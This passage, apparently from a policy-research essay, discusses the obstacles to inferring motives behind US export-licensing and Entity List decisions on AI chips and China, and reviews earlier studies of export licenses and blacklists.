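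The first obstacle is that there may be too few decisions to study. Suppose the US government approves 60% of license applications in calm months and 50% in months of intense rivalry. An investigator would need nearly 400 decisions from each type of month to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level. The decisions must also be made independently. If officials grant 500 licenses because of one new rule, those licenses provide little more evidence than a single decision.

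The second problem is secrecy. US law generally keeps license applications confidential, so outsiders learn about them from company accounts and leaks. Even complete records may miss companies that never apply because they expect a refusal, and under a presumption of denial that could be most companies.

The third obstacle is that possible causes tend to change at the same time. In the weeks before President Trump allowed H200 sales in December 2025, he met Xi Jinping, Huawei was making progress and Nvidia was lobbying hard. Statistics can't separate the effects of three causes that all changed just before one decision.

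### Studies of licenses and blacklists

At least one similar study has used export licenses. *Exporting Mass Destruction?* (Fuhrmann 2008) examined licensed American exports of dual-use goods to 128 countries between 1991 and 2001. Democracies received more of them, but countries that had or sought weapons of mass destruction did not necessarily receive less. These results suggest that the controls were not only about weapons. But licensed exports depend on what buyers ask for as well as on what officials allow, and a country with a weapons program may ask for more.

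The Entity List, the US government's public list of foreign organizations that need special licenses, is more promising for AI because each addition has a date, a name and a stated reason. The Belfer Center counts 58 Chinese parent companies added in 2019, and reports that most of the 180 Chinese companies added in 2020 worked in technology and surveillance. Research on the list has tended to study its effects on companies rather than why the government chose them. For example, *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, by Hayakawa and Yang, examines how being listed affects Chinese firms' research.

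An investigator could use the same list to study motive by comparing Chinese companies that are in the same industry and have similar military ties. If the government was much more likely to list those that had recently taken customers from American competitors, that would be evidence of a dominance motive. The government often adds companies in batches, so there would be fewer independent decisions than names. Publishing license decisions after a few years, without the companies' names, would help more and would reveal few commercial secrets.
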